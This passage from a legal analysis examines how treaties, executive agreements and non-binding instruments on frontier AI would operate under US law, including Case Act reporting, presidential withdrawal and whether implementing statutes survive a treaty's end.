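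*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran. The engineering company Dames & Moore had sued Iran's atomic energy agency for about $3.4 million it was owed. Under the agreement, the United States ended such lawsuits and sent the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. The justices upheld this, partly because a statute let the President control Iranian assets and partly because Congress had long accepted presidential settlements of claims. They stressed that they were not giving the President a general power to settle claims.

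*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the case most useful to a President who wants to override state AI laws. California required insurers to publish information about policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, many of them to Jews whom the Nazis later murdered. President Clinton had made an agreement with Germany to handle unpaid claims through a voluntary foundation. The agreement did not forbid state disclosure laws, but the Court struck down California's law 5–4 because it interfered with the President's approach.

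California now has a disclosure law for frontier AI developers. If Trump and Xi signed an agreement to share reports of serious AI incidents in confidence, a developer might argue that the state could no longer demand a separate report about the same incident, because disclosure would discourage the two governments from sharing.

That argument would probably fail. In *Medellín*, Roberts described these cases as covering "a narrow set of circumstances", the settlement of civil claims with foreign governments or citizens, and relied on Congress's long practice of accepting such settlements. Congress has no such practice for AI safety agreements. Of the nine justices who decided *Garamendi*, only Thomas was still on the Court at the start of 2026, and he had voted for California. The September arrangement with China would help a developer even less, since nothing in the published statements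 conflicts with a state's reporting rule.

A President acting alone would do better to use powers that Congress has already granted. Export control laws let the executive branch restrict which chips leave the country, and the President could promise another government to keep those restrictions. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A reporting rule could carry out part of an AI agreement, but nobody has shown that the Defense Production Act would support a ban.

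Existing statutes can also make a President willing to join a wider agreement without Congress. In 2013 the United States joined the Minamata Convention, which restricts mercury, as an executive agreement, on the ground that American law already met its requirements. If Congress first passed a strong frontier AI statute, a President could try to join an international agreement the same way, provided it required nothing beyond that statute. The agreement would give Congress no new power, but the United States would gain other countries' promises without needing 67 Senate votes.

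### What Congress learns about a non-binding deal

The dialogue and the incident channel look like non-binding arrangements, going by the statements the two governments have published. Neither statement commits the United States to limit any model. Such arrangements can still be useful, because officials can answer an urgent call at any hour without an act of Congress.

American law requires the executive branch to do little more than report such deals. The Case Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the text of every binding agreement that was not a treaty. The act now also covers significant non-binding instruments. Each month the department must send Congress the texts and explain the legal authority for each agreement or instrument, and it must publish most of the texts. If the senior member of either party on the Senate or House foreign affairs committee asks in writing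 for a particular non-binding instrument, the department must report it even if it considers the instrument insignificant.

The Case Act's reporting duties have gaps that matter for AI. The act covers written instruments, so if the Shenzhen understanding about military AI was only spoken between two presidents, there may be no text to send to Congress. Even if officials write it down, the exception for the armed forces and intelligence agencies might keep it out of the reports. Congress could still seek the details in other ways, such as by withholding money.

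The choice between the four forms looks like this for a cap on training runs:

| Form | Votes needed | Clearly adds to Congress's powers? | Could it stop the California company? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators if all attend | Yes, under *Missouri v. Holland* | Yes, once Congress passes a statute | In practice the President, after any notice |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities of both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | No | Yes, if the statute contains the ban | Probably the President, but the statute stays until Congress repeals it |
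| Sole executive agreement | None | No | Only through powers Congress has already granted | Any later President |
| Non-binding instrument | None | No | Only through powers Congress has already granted | Either government, at any time |

### How an agreement ends

Congress can stop an agreement from having any effect at home, even while the other country keeps its side. Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer who had lived in San Francisco for about twelve years, went to visit China in 1887 with a certificate that entitled him to return. Treaties with China also protected labourers like him. On October 1, 1888, while he was on his way back, Congress cancelled all such certificates. When his ship arrived a week later, officials would not let him land. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in 1889, although it accepted that Congress had broken the treaties.

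A President is more likely than Congress to end an AI treaty. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would leave its defence treaty with Taiwan, which allowed either side to withdraw after a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, saying that Carter needed their approval. A trial judge agreed, but the appeals court did not.

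In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that no court should decide. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early to decide, because Congress as a whole had not confronted the President. Only Justice William Brennan would have ruled that Carter had the power to end the treaty, and he relied on Carter's decision to recognize the government in Beijing. The case therefore does not establish that a President acting alone may withdraw from any treaty, but Presidents have acted as if it did.

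Reagan and Gorbachev's agreement, which has been cited in support of Sanders's proposal, is a discouraging example of how long a treaty binds. In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve their treaty banning medium-range missiles. In February 2019 Trump, who accused Russia of violating it, gave the required six months' notice, and the treaty ended that August without a Senate vote.

Less formal commitments can end faster. The State Department described the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and Trump left it less than three years later. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice, each time by presidential decision.

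In December 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids the President to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, unless two thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. The Senate could ask for a similar law before it approved an AI treaty. No court has tested whether Congress can limit the President this way, and a President might ignore such a law. After *Goldwater*, courts also seem unlikely to intervene, though Congress would be in a stronger position if it had legislated in advance.

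The notice period may matter more. The Council of Europe's convention lets a country leave about three months after it gives notice. Arms treaties have often required six months' notice and a statement that extraordinary events have endangered the country's supreme interests. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would last indefinitely but would also let a country leave after giving notice.

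Three months' notice would be very short for a cap on training compute. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working together would pass the institute's main limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours, and the looser limit of 10^27 in about four months. Unless other governments used the notice period to secure the chips or prepare their own response, the agreement would hardly restrain a departing country once that period ended.

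A breach by another country would not free the California company either. In 1910 Porter Charlton, an American accused of killing his wife in Italy, fought extradition, arguing that Italy had broken the extradition treaty by refusing to hand over its own citizens. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1913. Italy's breach gave the American government a reason to end the treaty, but the government had chosen to keep it, so it remained law. If China cheated on an AI agreement, the President could decide whether to leave it, and the company would have to obey the American statute in the meantime.

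### When the treaty has gone and the statute remains

Most of an AI statute would survive the end of the treaty because it would not depend on it. For example, the law protecting migratory birds no longer depends on the treaty with Britain, because the United States has since made similar treaties with Mexico, Japan and the Soviet Union. The law may not depend on treaties at all, because in a 1979 decision about artefacts made with feathers, the Supreme Court called the old assumption that the commerce power did not reach migratory wildlife "clearly flawed".

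The difficult case is a provision that only the treaty supports, such as a ban on unpaid local research. The Supreme Court does not seem to have decided what happens to such a provision when the treaty ends, but it faced a similar problem after Prohibition. The Eighteenth Amendment had given Congress power to ban alcohol nationally. The country repealed it in 1933, while Claude Chambers and Byrum Gibson were awaiting judgment or trial in North Carolina on liquor charges. The government wanted to continue the prosecutions because the two men had allegedly broken a law that was valid at the time, but the Court unanimously refused in *United States v. Chambers* (1934). It held that the law had lost its constitutional support to the extent that it rested on the amendment, so courts could not punish even earlier violations unless the judgment was already final.

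Applied to AI, this would mean that a defendant charged in May could go free if the treaty ended in June. The government could answer that repealing the Eighteenth Amendment removed a power from the Constitution, while ending a treaty would leave the treaty power in place. It could add that only Congress may repeal a statute, and that it would be odd if a President could cancel part of the criminal law by giving China notice of withdrawal.

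The mathematician has the better argument, at least for research she does after the treaty ends. Defenders of *Missouri v. Holland* say a treaty does not amend the Constitution because it only gives Congress a new occasion to use an existing power. If so, that occasion ends with the treaty. Holmes, who wrote *Missouri v. Holland*, said in a 1924 case about rent control in Washington that a law resting on an emergency or other particular facts "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change". Courts might allow a short transition. In 1948 the Supreme Court let federal rent controls continue under the war power after the fighting had stopped, because the war had caused the housing shortage. But it is hard to see what treaty obligation a research ban would implement after the treaty ended.

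A cap on commercial training runs raises the opposite problem, since under the commerce power it would remain in force after the treaty ended. The California company would then face a cap that no longer applied to its rivals abroad. Congress could prevent this by providing in the AI statute that the cap would be suspended if the agreement ended. The statute that implemented the North American trade agreement similarly provided that its main provisions would stop applying to any country that left.

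Whether Congress should include that clause depends on how easily it wants a President to be able to lift the cap. With the clause, a President could free American companies from the cap by giving notice of withdrawal. Without it, he would also have to persuade Congress to repeal the statute, so he would have less reason to leave the agreement and other governments would have more reason to trust the American promise.
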